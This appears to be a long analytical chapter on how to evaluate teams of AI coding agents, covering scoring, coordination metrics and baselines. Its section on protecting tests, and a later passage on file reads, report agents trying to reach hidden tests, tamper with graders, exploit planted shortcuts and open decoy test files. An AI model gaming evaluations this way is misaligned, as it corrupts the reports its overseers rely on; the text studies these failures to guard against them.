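After running the tests, the grader has to turn the results into a score. The scoring method matters a great deal in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), a benchmark of 101 software assignments, each in a different repository. One agent joins a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues and starts with a brief handoff note. It has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions and write the code. The grader then uses private tests to score the result.

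The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and should pass when the work is complete. But they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*. The gap was smaller on Stripe's benchmark of payment integrations, where the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check, according to Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*.

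Such gaps arise partly because the chances of getting each part right multiply. The requirements for a SWE-CoWork assignment are spread over about six colleagues on average. If an assignment had six independent parts and an agent got each right 63% of the time, it would get all six right about 6% of the time ($0.63^6$), which is close to the actual rate.

But treating an assignment as six independent parts gives the wrong prediction when the agent has more information. When Xuan supplied the complete requirements at the start, GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests. If six independent parts each succeeded 79% of the time, complete success would rise to about 24%, but it didn't change. The extra information must have helped mainly with assignments that still had another problem, which could have been an unfinished feature, a mistake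 in the code or, in some cases, a faulty test that no correct solution would pass.

An experimenter who looked only at complete assignments would therefore conclude that the extra information made no difference. The complete score also hardly distinguishes between weaker models. According to a news item on a Russian technology site, *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026), the other nine models scored between 0% and 1%.

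A fractional score can reward work that nobody could use. Suppose two teams each attempt ten instances with ten tests in each.

| Team | First five instances | Last five instances | Tests passed | Instances completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 10 tests | 9 of 10 tests | 90% | 0% |
| Y | 10 of 10 tests | 4 of 10 tests | 70% | 50% |

Team X passes more tests, but team Y completes more instances. X's work may be more valuable if the missing test checks a rare edge case, but Y's is clearly better if that test checks whether the program starts.

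Fractional scoring especially inflates the results of teams that don't coordinate. When ParallACT's parallel agents failed on a pair of contradictory requirements, the merged code usually met one of the two. That code would earn half marks even though one agent's work had displaced the other's. A benchmark of teamwork should therefore report results on tests that depend on several agents' changes separately from results on tests of individual parts.

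The score should also exclude tests that passed before the team started, or at least count them separately. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs in interactive software and repair them. The best agent fixed the target behaviour in 59% of tasks and preserved existing behaviour in all of them. The average of the two is 79.5%, but an agent that did nothing would score 50%. Likewise, in one condition of *Take It From Here* (2026), which tests agents on taking over existing projects, 184 of 219 submissions built successfully and broke nothing but failed the target test. If building successfully, breaking nothing and passing the target test each earned a third of the marks, those 184 submissions would still score 67%.

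Other rules fall between the two extremes. *EverydayBench* (2026) counts a task as passed if its overall score is at least 85% and no component falls below a minimum. The minimum prevents a strong tokenizer from making up for a pipeline that doesn't run. But a threshold can exaggerate small differences. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which grades multi-stage professional projects, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged within five points of each other on intermediate work. With a threshold of 90 points, Claude passed 50% of the subtasks and GPT passed 36%. Every system also scored at least 11 points lower on the final deliverables than on intermediate work, so scores for the parts are a poor substitute for testing the finished product.

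The best solution is to report both the share of instances completed and the share of requirements met, and to decide in advance which one determines the ranking. Requirements are a better unit than tests, because counting tests gives a module with 90 tests nine times the weight of one with ten. All tasks in an average should use the same kind of score. LATTE's overall accuracy probably breaks this rule by averaging an all-or-nothing score for debugging with a fractional one for the library.

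### Protecting the tests from the agents

An agent that can't see the tests may try to reach them or to influence the grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports such attempts in 38 (1.3%) of 2,912 long engineering trials with fourteen models. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code and its own checking software. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit, which the researchers set to zero.

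Attempts are much more common when a shortcut is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents exploited them, or tried to, in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that emphasised valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and definitions differ, but they suggest that removing opportunities works better than asking agents not to use them.

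Teams increase the risk because more agents have more chances to find a leak. If each of five agents had an independent 1.3% chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 6.3%. Agents also share files and messages, so one agent's discovery can reach the whole team, and a teammate may use a leaked answer without knowing where it came from. Anyone checking a suspicious result therefore needs the records of every agent, including those that didn't write the final code.

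The team's environment should not contain the private tests during the run. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) tests only the final files, in a fresh environment with no network access and fixed versions of the software the project needs. A team benchmark should also clear shared folders and any saved memory between trials, because something discovered in one trial could help a team in the next.

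### Reusing a private suite

A suite can lose its value even if no agent ever sees it. Developers who score a framework repeatedly will keep the changes that raise its score, and some of those changes will have helped only by luck. If they try 20 equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. New trials on the same instances will remove this error, but only new instances can show whether the developers have fitted the framework to the old ones.

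*AgentSWE* (2026) shows how large the second problem can be. Coding agents built or improved other agents, which the researchers then graded on unseen cases. The builders often fitted their work to the cases they could see. When optimising an existing agent, none closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. Human developers may be more careful, but they face the same temptation when they use a single score to decide whether to keep a change.

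The designer can release one set of instances for development and keep another for a single final comparison. This is especially important when the same researchers build the framework and the benchmark, as they did with LATTE. A second set is fairly easy to make for the datasets and bug combinations described earlier, because the designer can generate new versions with the same structure.

A model can also remember a public project's original solution even when the tests are hidden, as in the Django example earlier. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) starts from real code changes and business scenarios but rewrites each one as a short, informal request, so that the wording isn't public. This makes a task harder to recognise, but a model may still remember the code if the original change was public. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers designed and built every task themselves.

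### Letting outsiders check the tests

Keeping tests private makes bad ones harder to find. OpenAI's reviewers could examine the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they had access to the tasks and their tests. If a benchmark publishes only scores, outsiders can't tell whether a low score comes from poor teamwork or from a test that rejects correct work.

Publishing some of the tasks, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* does, lets readers see how the designers write tests, though the private tasks may be better or worse. The designers can choose the public tasks at random to make the sample more representative, and let independent reviewers examine the private ones under a non-disclosure agreement.

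After the final comparison, the designer can publish the private tests and every team's submission so that outsiders can rerun the grading and dispute individual results. The designer can then write new tests for the next round. To prove that the tests didn't change after the scores came in, the designer can publish a cryptographic hash of the suite before the first trial. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. The hash reveals nothing useful about the tests, but once they are public, anyone can recalculate it and confirm that they haven't changed.

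## Measuring coordination during the run

To show how a team produced its work, the benchmark's software has to log who wrote what, who told whom, and when.

The resulting counts are easy to misread because most signs of bad teamwork can also come from good teamwork, and a team can look well coordinated when one agent does all the work.

### Conflicts and inactivity in LATTE

Mieczkowski and colleagues logged several such measures for LATTE and compared them with the leader-and-workers and leaderless teams. The table gives averages per trial.

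| Measure | What it counts | LATTE | Leader and workers | Leaderless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites | An agent replaces a teammate's work from an earlier round | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Concurrent writes | Two agents write to the same function at once | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Discarded output | Characters written that are not in the final product | 5,236 | 45,436 | 78,062 |
| Messages | Messages between agents | 20.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
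| Activity | Share of rounds in which agents are active | 48.7% | 80% | 100% |

LATTE has the lowest figure in every row, but team size explains some of the other differences. The leaderless team's five agents form ten pairs, while the led team's four workers form six. The leaderless team had 3.5 overwrites per pair and the led team had 3.8, so having a leader may not have reduced overwriting. LATTE also had four workers, and its figure is 0.7.

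A benchmark should report conflicts together with the share of the final code that each agent wrote, because a team in which one agent does everything has no conflicts. MetaGPT is close to such a team, since a single engineer writes the files, but it had the lowest average accuracy of the five teams.

An overwrite may be a repair. When LATTE's lead orders a second agent to check a finished subtask, any correction to a teammate's work counts as an overwrite. A framework with such checks can therefore have more overwrites than one without them. To separate repairs from damage, the software can save the code before and after each overwrite and run the tests on both versions. The overwrite was a repair if a failing test starts to pass and nothing else breaks, but it damaged working code if a passing test starts to fail.

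Counting checks can also mislead. Leads ordered them in 19% of trials, mostly in difficult ones, where teams needed an average of 18.1 rounds. Trials that succeeded in an average of 8.1 rounds had no checks. Leads are more likely to order a check when the work is already going badly, so this difference doesn't mean that checking slows a team down.

An agent that revises a bad draft produces more discarded output than one that submits the draft unchanged. The measure also depends on how agents edit files. Suppose an agent corrects one line of a 3,000-character file by sending the whole file again. Subtracting the length of the final file from the total number of characters the agent wrote gives 3,000 discarded characters, but a line-by-line comparison might give 40. When frameworks use different editing tools, the designer should compare successive versions of each file line by line.

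Leaving workers inactive saves tokens when they have nothing useful to do, as when three of them are waiting for the fourth to finish the library's pipeline. But if three modules are ready to start, the team is losing time. A better measure is the number of idle workers who could have started a ready subtask. LATTE's software activates agents only when there is a reason to, so its 48.7% partly reflects the scheduling rule. The 80% for the led team is puzzling, because the published procedure runs all five agents in every round. It would make sense if only the four workers counted as active.

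### What a message count leaves out

LATTE's agents sent fewer messages and fewer total characters than the other two teams, so Mieczkowski and colleagues call the messages leaner. But LATTE's average message was longer, at about 2,080 characters, compared with 1,590 in the led team and 1,740 in the leaderless one.

A message count also depends on whether a message to the whole team counts once or once per recipient. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged every message, file read and file write in 1,902 runs, mostly by teams of agents on small Python tasks. On a task with sixteen steps, teams of eight and teams of sixteen both sent about 47 messages per run, but the larger teams mostly wrote to everyone at once. Counted once per recipient, the total is about 121 for teams of eight and 522 for teams of sixteen.

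Agents can also coordinate through files, which a message count doesn't include. In one set of runs, eight agents held different parts of a specification, and two of them had contradictory rules. Teams that could choose how to communicate sent 134 messages per run and succeeded 79% of the time, while teams that had to use shared files sent 26 messages per run and succeeded 80%.

More discussion also doesn't guarantee agreement. On an eight-step invoicing task, teams of two and four succeeded in nine out of ten runs. Teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed all ten runs in the same way: the agent calculating the tax and the agent formatting the invoices never agreed whether to round at each step or only at the end. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the successful teams of four.

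A log should record which files each agent opened as well as the number of reads. An agent that reads a teammate's code is more likely to write something compatible, but a total count can include reads of other files. In one group of runs, teams of eight read files 38.8 times on average, but only about 15 of those reads were in the team's own workspace. Most of the others were of the reference solution, the hidden tests or files from other runs. Destefanis and Aste then replaced the hidden material with decoys, and in 80% of 244 further runs an agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests.

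These measures also vary widely between batches of runs. Destefanis and Aste ran some team configurations in two batches, with the same model and identical prompts. One configuration averaged 31.4 messages per run in one batch and 2.0 in the other. The difference between LATTE's 20.4 messages and the led team's 31.4 is much smaller, so it needs confirmation from a second batch.

### When agents choose their own work

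In Experiment 2 of *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski and colleagues used the same functions, models and team sizes as in Experiment 1, but let the agents choose their own work instead of assigning it in advance.

The typical self-assigning team was slower than a single agent, with a median speedup of 0.88, compared with 1.36 for preassigned teams. Self-assigning teams had a median of 19 test failures, while preassigned teams had 4. They also sent more messages and had more idle rounds. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

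The 0.88 probably overstates how well the self-assigning teams did. When a run reached the round limit, the researchers repeated it up to twice and excluded it if it still didn't finish. They needed 91 repeats, all for self-assigning teams.

The difference in test failures is harder to interpret. Every test run covered the whole suite, so an agent that ran the tests when only five of the twenty functions existed would see failures for the other fifteen. The count therefore goes up when agents test early and often, which is usually good practice. Counting tests that passed and later failed would better measure how often agents break each other's work.

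The study defines an idle round as one in which an agent communicates but completes no work. An agent halfway through a long function might therefore count as idle. Idle agents in this study still used tokens, whereas an inactive agent in LATTE makes no model call.

Self-assigning teams had less delay from their slowest agent. The median gap between the slowest reply and the average reply in a round was 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.64 for preassigned teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute this to faster agents picking up unfinished work. But the gap measures reply speed, not progress. The Claude agent that reported being blocked for 13 rounds in a row could have replied promptly every time without increasing the gap.

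The LATTE study instead measured how long workers took to complete a subtask, which would reveal the blocked agent. The average was 39.2 seconds for LATTE and 75.6 for the static graph, and the 95th percentiles were 130 and 294 seconds. But teams that divide the work into smaller pieces do better on this measure, and LATTE's graphs grew to contain more subtasks than the static ones. A designer can remove this advantage by giving both teams the same subtasks.

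### AsynCodeBench: testing each dependency

A team can have few conflicts and still produce parts that don't fit together. *AsynCodeBench* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether the parts fit. It has 19 tasks from 16 public code repositories, with 52 dependencies between parts that different agents write. The researchers fixed the list of dependencies before testing any model, and three reviewers checked each one.

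Every dependency has producer, consumer and integration checks. In the four-part library from the introduction, the keyword finder depends on the tokenizer. The producer checks would test whether the tokenizer returns words in the required format, and the consumer checks would test whether the keyword finder handles that format correctly. The integration checks would run the two together. If the producer and consumer checks pass but the integration checks fail, the two parts are probably incompatible. If the producer checks fail, the agent assigned to the tokenizer may simply have been unable to write it.

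Only the integration checks count towards the score, and all of them must pass. Let $I_{d,t}$ be 1 if dependency $d$ passes at checkpoint $t$ and 0 otherwise. Checkpoints mostly follow attempts to merge an agent's work, and the last one, $T$, is the final evaluation. For a set of dependencies $\mathcal{A}$, the dependency pass rate is

$$\text{ADPR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{A}} I_{d,T}.$$

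The resolution step is the first checkpoint at which a dependency holds, divided by $T+1$ so that runs of different lengths are comparable:

$$\widetilde{\text{DRS}}_d = \frac{\min\{t : I_{d,t}=1\}}{T+1}.$$

A dependency that never holds gets a value of 1. Suppose a team building the four-part library has four checkpoints. After the second, the agent on the tokenizer changes its output format, and only the agent on the keyword finder adapts.

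| Dependency | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Resolution step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer to keywords | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Tokenizer to sentiment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Keywords to pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Sentiment to pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Two of the four dependencies hold at the end, so the pass rate is 50%. The average resolution step is 0.65. The sentiment scorer's dependency on the tokenizer broke at the third checkpoint but still has a good resolution step of 0.4, so the resolution step should be reported with the pass rate.

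The resolution step also depends on how often a team merges. It is 1/2 for a team with one checkpoint if every dependency holds there, and 3/10 for a team with nine checkpoints if every dependency first holds at the third, even if the second team took longer by the clock. Zhang and colleagues found that dependencies tended to start holding in bursts, often between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the checkpoints. But half or more of the cases in that range came from runs with three checkpoints, where only the second can fall within it.

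### High test scores with broken dependencies

Ten open-weight models attempted all 19 tasks, giving 190 outcomes for each way of organising the work. The last column counts outcomes that passed at least 80% of the tests but satisfied fewer than half the dependencies.

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Dependencies satisfied | High tests, low dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 51.0% | 27.4% | 24 of 190 |
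| Specialists in turn | 47.9% | 22.7% | 24 of 190 |
| Specialists in parallel | 41.9% | 14.2% | 30 of 190 |
| Parallel, with a manager who can't edit code | 48.0% | 18.8% | 32 of 190 |
| Parallel, with a manager who can edit code | 57.4% | 31.3% | 31 of 190 |

Zhang and colleagues cite the 32 outcomes in the fourth row, 26 of which satisfied no dependencies, as evidence that good test scores can hide coordination failures. But a single agent, which had no teammates to coordinate with, produced 24 such outcomes, so much of the gap must have another cause.

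One likely cause is that the dependency checks are demanding. Each dependency averages about four integration checks. If each check passed independently 80% of the time, all four would pass only 41% of the time. Tasks also have few dependencies, and seven of the 19 tasks have only two, so satisfying fewer than half in those tasks means satisfying none.

One missing piece of code can also break several dependencies. In a task from the compiler project Apache TVM, a team passed 24 of 28 tests but satisfied neither of the two dependencies. Both dependencies and all four failed tests relied on the same unfinished code. The tests detected the fault, but the team lost 14% of the test score and the whole dependency score. The required inputs were available, so the agent assigned to the unfinished code may simply have found it too hard.

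Even so, working in parallel seems to have widened the gap. Among outcomes with test scores above 50%, a single agent had a dependency score below 50% in 45% of cases, compared with 66% for specialists working in parallel without a manager. The best test of the measure is to compare specialists who worked in parallel with those who took turns, since both divided the work in the same way. Working in parallel lowered the test score by about an eighth and the dependency score by more than a third.

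A benchmark that uses dependency checks should therefore run a single agent through them too. It should also report the share of individual integration checks that pass, and how many dependencies fail even though both sides pass their own checks, because those failures are the best evidence of poor coordination.

### Scores that language models assign

Earlier work relied more on language models to judge teamwork. In MultiAgentBench, Zhu and colleagues had a model rate communication and planning on five-point scales and average the two. Another measure divided each task into milestones, and a model recorded which agents contributed to each. With $N$ agents, $M$ milestones and $n_j$ milestones to which agent $j$ contributed, the team's score was

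$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

A good division of labour doesn't raise the score under this formula. If four agents complete one milestone each, the score is 4/16, or 25%, the same as if one agent completes all four while the others do nothing. The score reaches 100% only if every agent contributes to every milestone.

MASEval, a newer evaluation library, includes a corrected version of the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, but its maintainers have not yet validated the results against the original. MASEval also can't calculate the communication score unless the framework supplies a suitable message log. For code, executable checks like those in AsynCodeBench mean that a model doesn't have to judge whether the parts fit together.

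Another approach is to classify what went wrong. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. It draws on 1,642 run records from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). In a later check for *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), human and model labels for the main failure matched in 35 of 40 records. However, some kinds of failure can occur only when agents communicate, so a framework without messages will seem free of them.

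Labelling a problem in a run also doesn't prove that it caused the run to fail. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs, but also in 14% of its successful ones. Several of MAST's creators have since moved from a fixed list of failures to a separate list for each system, derived from that system's own records (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*). Separate lists help developers improve one system, but comparing frameworks requires a common list, which a designer could derive from all the frameworks' records together.

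### Matching measures to properties

None of these counts measures replanning well. Measuring it requires a log that links each change of plan to the finding that prompted it and doesn't record retries or changes of worker as changes of plan.

| Measure | Property it informs | What to record with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites and concurrent writes | Dependency consistency, indirectly | Test results before and after, and each agent's share of the code |
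| Discarded output | Parallel work, through duplicated effort | Whether the agent was revising its own draft |
| Messages | No single property | Recipients, and coordination through files |
| Idle rounds and inactivity | Parallel work | Whether a subtask was ready to start |
| Delay from the slowest agent | Parallel work | The size of each subtask |
| Tests that pass and later fail | Dependency consistency | Which agent's change broke the test |
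| Dependency pass rate | Dependency consistency | A single agent's rate, and the producer and consumer checks |
| Resolution step | When consistency is first achieved | The number of checkpoints, and whether the dependency broke again |
| Plan changes that follow a finding | Adaptive replanning | The finding, and whether the change improved the result |

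## Choosing baselines and giving each framework the same means

A detailed log can show that a team's parts fit together, but not whether one agent would have done the task just as well. To claim that coordination helped, a researcher has to rule out other explanations for the team's score.

| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| One agent with the whole task | The task didn't need a team |
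| One agent with the team's budget | The team only did better because it used more compute |
| Independent attempts, with the best one kept | The team only did better because it had more chances |
| The same team without the feature under test | Something else about the team produced the gain |

The LATTE study includes only the last of these, the static graph, which removed several features at once. Without single-agent runs, the study can rank five kinds of team but can't show that any of them was worth using. If one agent could repair all eight functions in the debugging task with a quarter of LATTE's tokens, using LATTE would waste money even if it were the best of the five teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that a single agent may be enough for short or simple tasks, and LATTE finished two of their three tasks in less than four minutes.

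### Separating teamwork from extra attempts

Five agents have five chances to find a solution, even if they never communicate. If one agent succeeded in $s$ of $n$ trials, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen trials succeeded is

$$\text{best@}k = 1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) used this baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. On one game, a single agent succeeded in 6 of 64 trials (9.4%). The formula gives 39.9% for the best of five independent agents. Teams of five that could communicate succeeded every time. About a third of the gap between one agent and the team therefore comes from having five attempts. The rest comes from working together, including the instruction that each agent start with a different approach.

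For tasks with a numerical score, the expected best of $N$ attempts is roughly $\mu + \sigma a_N$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of one agent's score and $a_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8 on a machine-learning task. Since $a_{10}$ is 1.54, the best of ten agents should score about 70.3. The measured score was 69.1, and a team of ten averaged 79.0. The team scored 27 points more than one agent, but taking the best of ten separate agents accounts for 17 of those points. A team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of 12 tasks.

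Using several independent attempts as the baseline, instead of a single attempt by one agent, can reverse a result. *PACE* (2026) examined 318 comparisons from five studies. In 53 of them, a team beat the single attempt but not the several independent attempts.

Keeping the best attempt requires some way to recognise it. On LATTE's debugging task, a user could run the public tests on five repaired libraries and keep the best. On the library task, only the grader could identify the best attempt, because the tests are private. For tasks with private tests, a designer should therefore report both the best score among the attempts, as an upper bound, and the score of the attempt that a model or script picks without seeing those tests.

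### Giving one agent the team's budget

Raising an agent's spending limit isn't enough to equalize spending, because the agent may stop long before it reaches the limit. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, a single agent spent an average of $5.69 on a ProgramBench task before it declared the work complete, while an agent that could delegate to subagents spent $18.32. For three hard tasks, the researchers made agents continue whenever they stopped. At equal cost, the agent with subagents finished clearly ahead on one task, behind on another and about level on the third.

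A longer session may also be a poor use of the money. On the machine-learning task just described, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its mean score only from 52.0 to 52.7. On the three hard ProgramBench tasks, agents progressed faster in the first hour when they started a new conversation with the existing code than when they resumed the old one. A designer should try both continuing the session and starting a new conversation, along with independent attempts and a higher reasoning-effort setting, which makes the model think for longer, and use the strongest result as the baseline for the team.

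Whether two budgets are equal depends on whether they are measured in dollars or hours. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compared a team with one agent at speeding up software that runs a language model. After each had spent $200, the team had reached a speedup of 1.056 and the single agent 1.047. But the single agent could spend only $200 in the 20 hours allowed, whereas the team spent $509 and reached 1.083. The team's main advantage on this task was that it could spend more before the deadline. On a second task, the team was clearly better at equal spending, reaching a speedup of 2.13 after $300, compared with 1.65 for the single agent.

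*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) instead fixed the total number of model calls. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic scored 0.015 higher than one agent, a difference that could easily be chance. With two to three times the single agent's compute, the team only tied.

### Removing one feature at a time

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested a single feature by running the same teams on ProgramBench with and without a tool for sending messages while agents worked. Teams running on the two stronger models scored about the same either way, while teams running on the weakest scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with the tool. Most messages were progress reports to the lead, which already received each worker's result. They also gave the single agent and the team the same advice about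 planning, writing and checking code, so that the advice couldn't explain the team's higher score.

Wang and colleagues' test of managers is less well controlled. They removed a forum where agents shared their findings and added a manager who assigned all the work. Scores fell below those of independent agents on three tasks, but this doesn't show that assigning work is harmful, because the workers also lost the ability to read one another's results. A third version, with both a manager and a forum, would separate the two effects.

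### Four comparisons from 2026

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, published in November, used 30 randomly chosen tasks from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench. The main agent either worked alone or could start up to 20 subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted both sets, and two newer models attempted the ProgramBench tasks. Subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. A single task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points. At equal cost, the main agent did as well or better alone.

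On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.8 points from subagents, at nearly four times the cost. The researchers then told a single agent to try out the whole interface of the reference program (the one it has to rebuild) before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. This extra instruction raised the score by 6.7 points for 50% more money, which suggests that much of the team's advantage came from more checking. However, the median gain was 4.9 points for subagents and only 1.3 for the instruction, so a few tasks must account for much of the instruction's 6.7-point gain. The instruction made little difference to the two newer models, which also gained less from subagents (6.0 and 2.8 points).

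In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 354 tasks in October with three products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. Each product ran each task once with subagents and once without, for 2,124 runs in total, with the same model, prompt and time limit. With subagents, the products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and the overall share of tasks solved changed by −11.9 to +2.3 percentage points.

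The results varied widely between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks need only a small fix, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% and Kimi Code's from 77% to 59%. Codex stayed at 71%. On LoopsBench, which has the largest tasks, Claude Code rose from 7% to 21%, but that is a gain of only four tasks out of 28.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a lead and up to five subagents at building 50 web applications. It ran each arrangement once at each of two levels of reasoning effort.

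| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per app, one agent | Cost per app, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only the 7.3-point gain in the first row was statistically significant. A single GPT 6 Sol agent at maximum effort scored 4.1 points more than the medium-effort team, but it cost 1.6 times as much and took three times as long. A comparison at medium effort alone would have left out the option of spending money on more effort from one agent instead of on a team.

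The September study by Park and colleagues is much more favourable to teams. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with 64 trials per game for a single agent and 20 per game for each size of team. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the teams would have taken 33 independent agents. Most of the gain came from two games. Teams of five solved one of these in 65% of trials, while no single agent solved it.

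They also tested one agent with five times the usual number of moves on the two games where teams of five had solved 65% and 15% of their trials. The single agent solved at most 10% of its trials on the first game and none on the second, so the extra moves didn't replace communication.

### Why teams did well in one study and poorly in others

Part of the explanation is what the teams had to produce. In the ARC games, every agent worked on the same problem, and a team succeeded if any agent did. One agent's mistake might waste a teammate's time but couldn't ruin the teammate's solution. In the three coding studies, agents built parts of one program, so a missing part or a bad merge could make the whole program fail.

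For example, in a run from Li and colleagues, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two subagents had reported back when time ran out. The main agent never assembled or tested the program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

Agents also need to recognise which of their teammates' ideas are worth copying. In an ARC game, clearing a level shows that a discovery was right. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents often can't tell which partial solution is better, Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did no better than the better of two working separately. Coding tasks with hidden tests pose the same difficulty unless agents have something else to check against, such as a reference program.

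Even with good feedback, a team doesn't always beat separate agents. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) compared teams of four with four separate agents on 170 game tasks, under the same limits on tokens and submissions. The teams averaged 59.8% progress, compared with 65.2% for the best of four separate agents. Unlike in the ARC study, the team's agents exchanged code and results midway through instead of continuously, and a single agent already reached 47.8%, which made extra attempts more likely to succeed without help.

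Each agent also needs enough resources to find something worth sharing. When Park and colleagues split one agent's allowance of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent on both games they tested.

The size of the task probably matters too. Across the three products that Li and colleagues tested, subagents lowered the share of tests passed by an average of 8.3 points on RepoZero, which has the smallest of the long tasks, and raised it by an average of 4.3 points on LoopsBench. ProgramBench is little help in judging this trend, because Claude Code and Kimi Code passed less than 2% of its tests with or without subagents. The 40-minute limit was probably too short.

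LATTE's library task resembles the coding studies more than the ARC games. The team has to deliver one product and can't see the tests, and the job takes a few minutes. One agent might therefore match the best team's 40%, although a team could still be faster because the five modules are independent.

### Unequal prompts and an old baseline in LATTE

The prompts for the LATTE and static-graph leads included a sentence of advice not to let two agents write to the same function at once, but the prompts for the leader-and-workers and leaderless teams did not. LATTE's agents wrote to the same function at once far less often than agents in those two teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute this to explicit assignments and dependency tracking, but the advice might account for some of the difference. Adding it to the other teams' prompts would be an easy way to test this.

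LATTE's lead also had a planning phase before the first round, while the leader-and-workers team had none. That team's lead could have used one to write a plan in ordinary text. LATTE's software kept only the last 10 messages in the lead's context and the last 20 in each worker's. The paper mentions no such limits for the leader-and-workers and leaderless teams. If those teams kept longer histories, they would have used more tokens regardless of how well they coordinated.

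All five teams had 40 rounds, but the amount of work a team could do in a round varied. The leaderless team could take up to 200 agent turns, because all five agents ran in every round. In MetaGPT, each agent waited for another's output, so most of the team was usually inactive.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also used an old version of MetaGPT, the original 2023 code, because it follows the fixed pipeline in the MetaGPT paper. That is reasonable for testing the pipeline, but MetaGPT's 34% average accuracy is poor evidence about its current versions or about pipelines in general. The same five roles could run on the software that LATTE uses, with the same editing tools and working directory. If accuracy rose sharply, the old code would have been responsible for much of the low score.

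### Planning and information in NP-Bench

NP-Bench, the benchmark in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, gives one condition more information than the others. In its main test with live agents, one agent changes an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents. Another agent writes code that adds up invoices. The test has three conditions:

- With no coordination, the second agent knows nothing about the change.
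- With reactive warnings, it learns only that a teammate may be editing a file.
- With planning, it receives the exact change and an instruction to write for the new field, and the software merges the first agent's work before its own.

With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs with planning succeeded and no run in the other conditions did. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with planning. However, the agent knew the new field's name and units only in the planning condition. That information might have been enough without a plan, since an accurate message about a teammate's change was enough in most of Xia and colleagues' runs.

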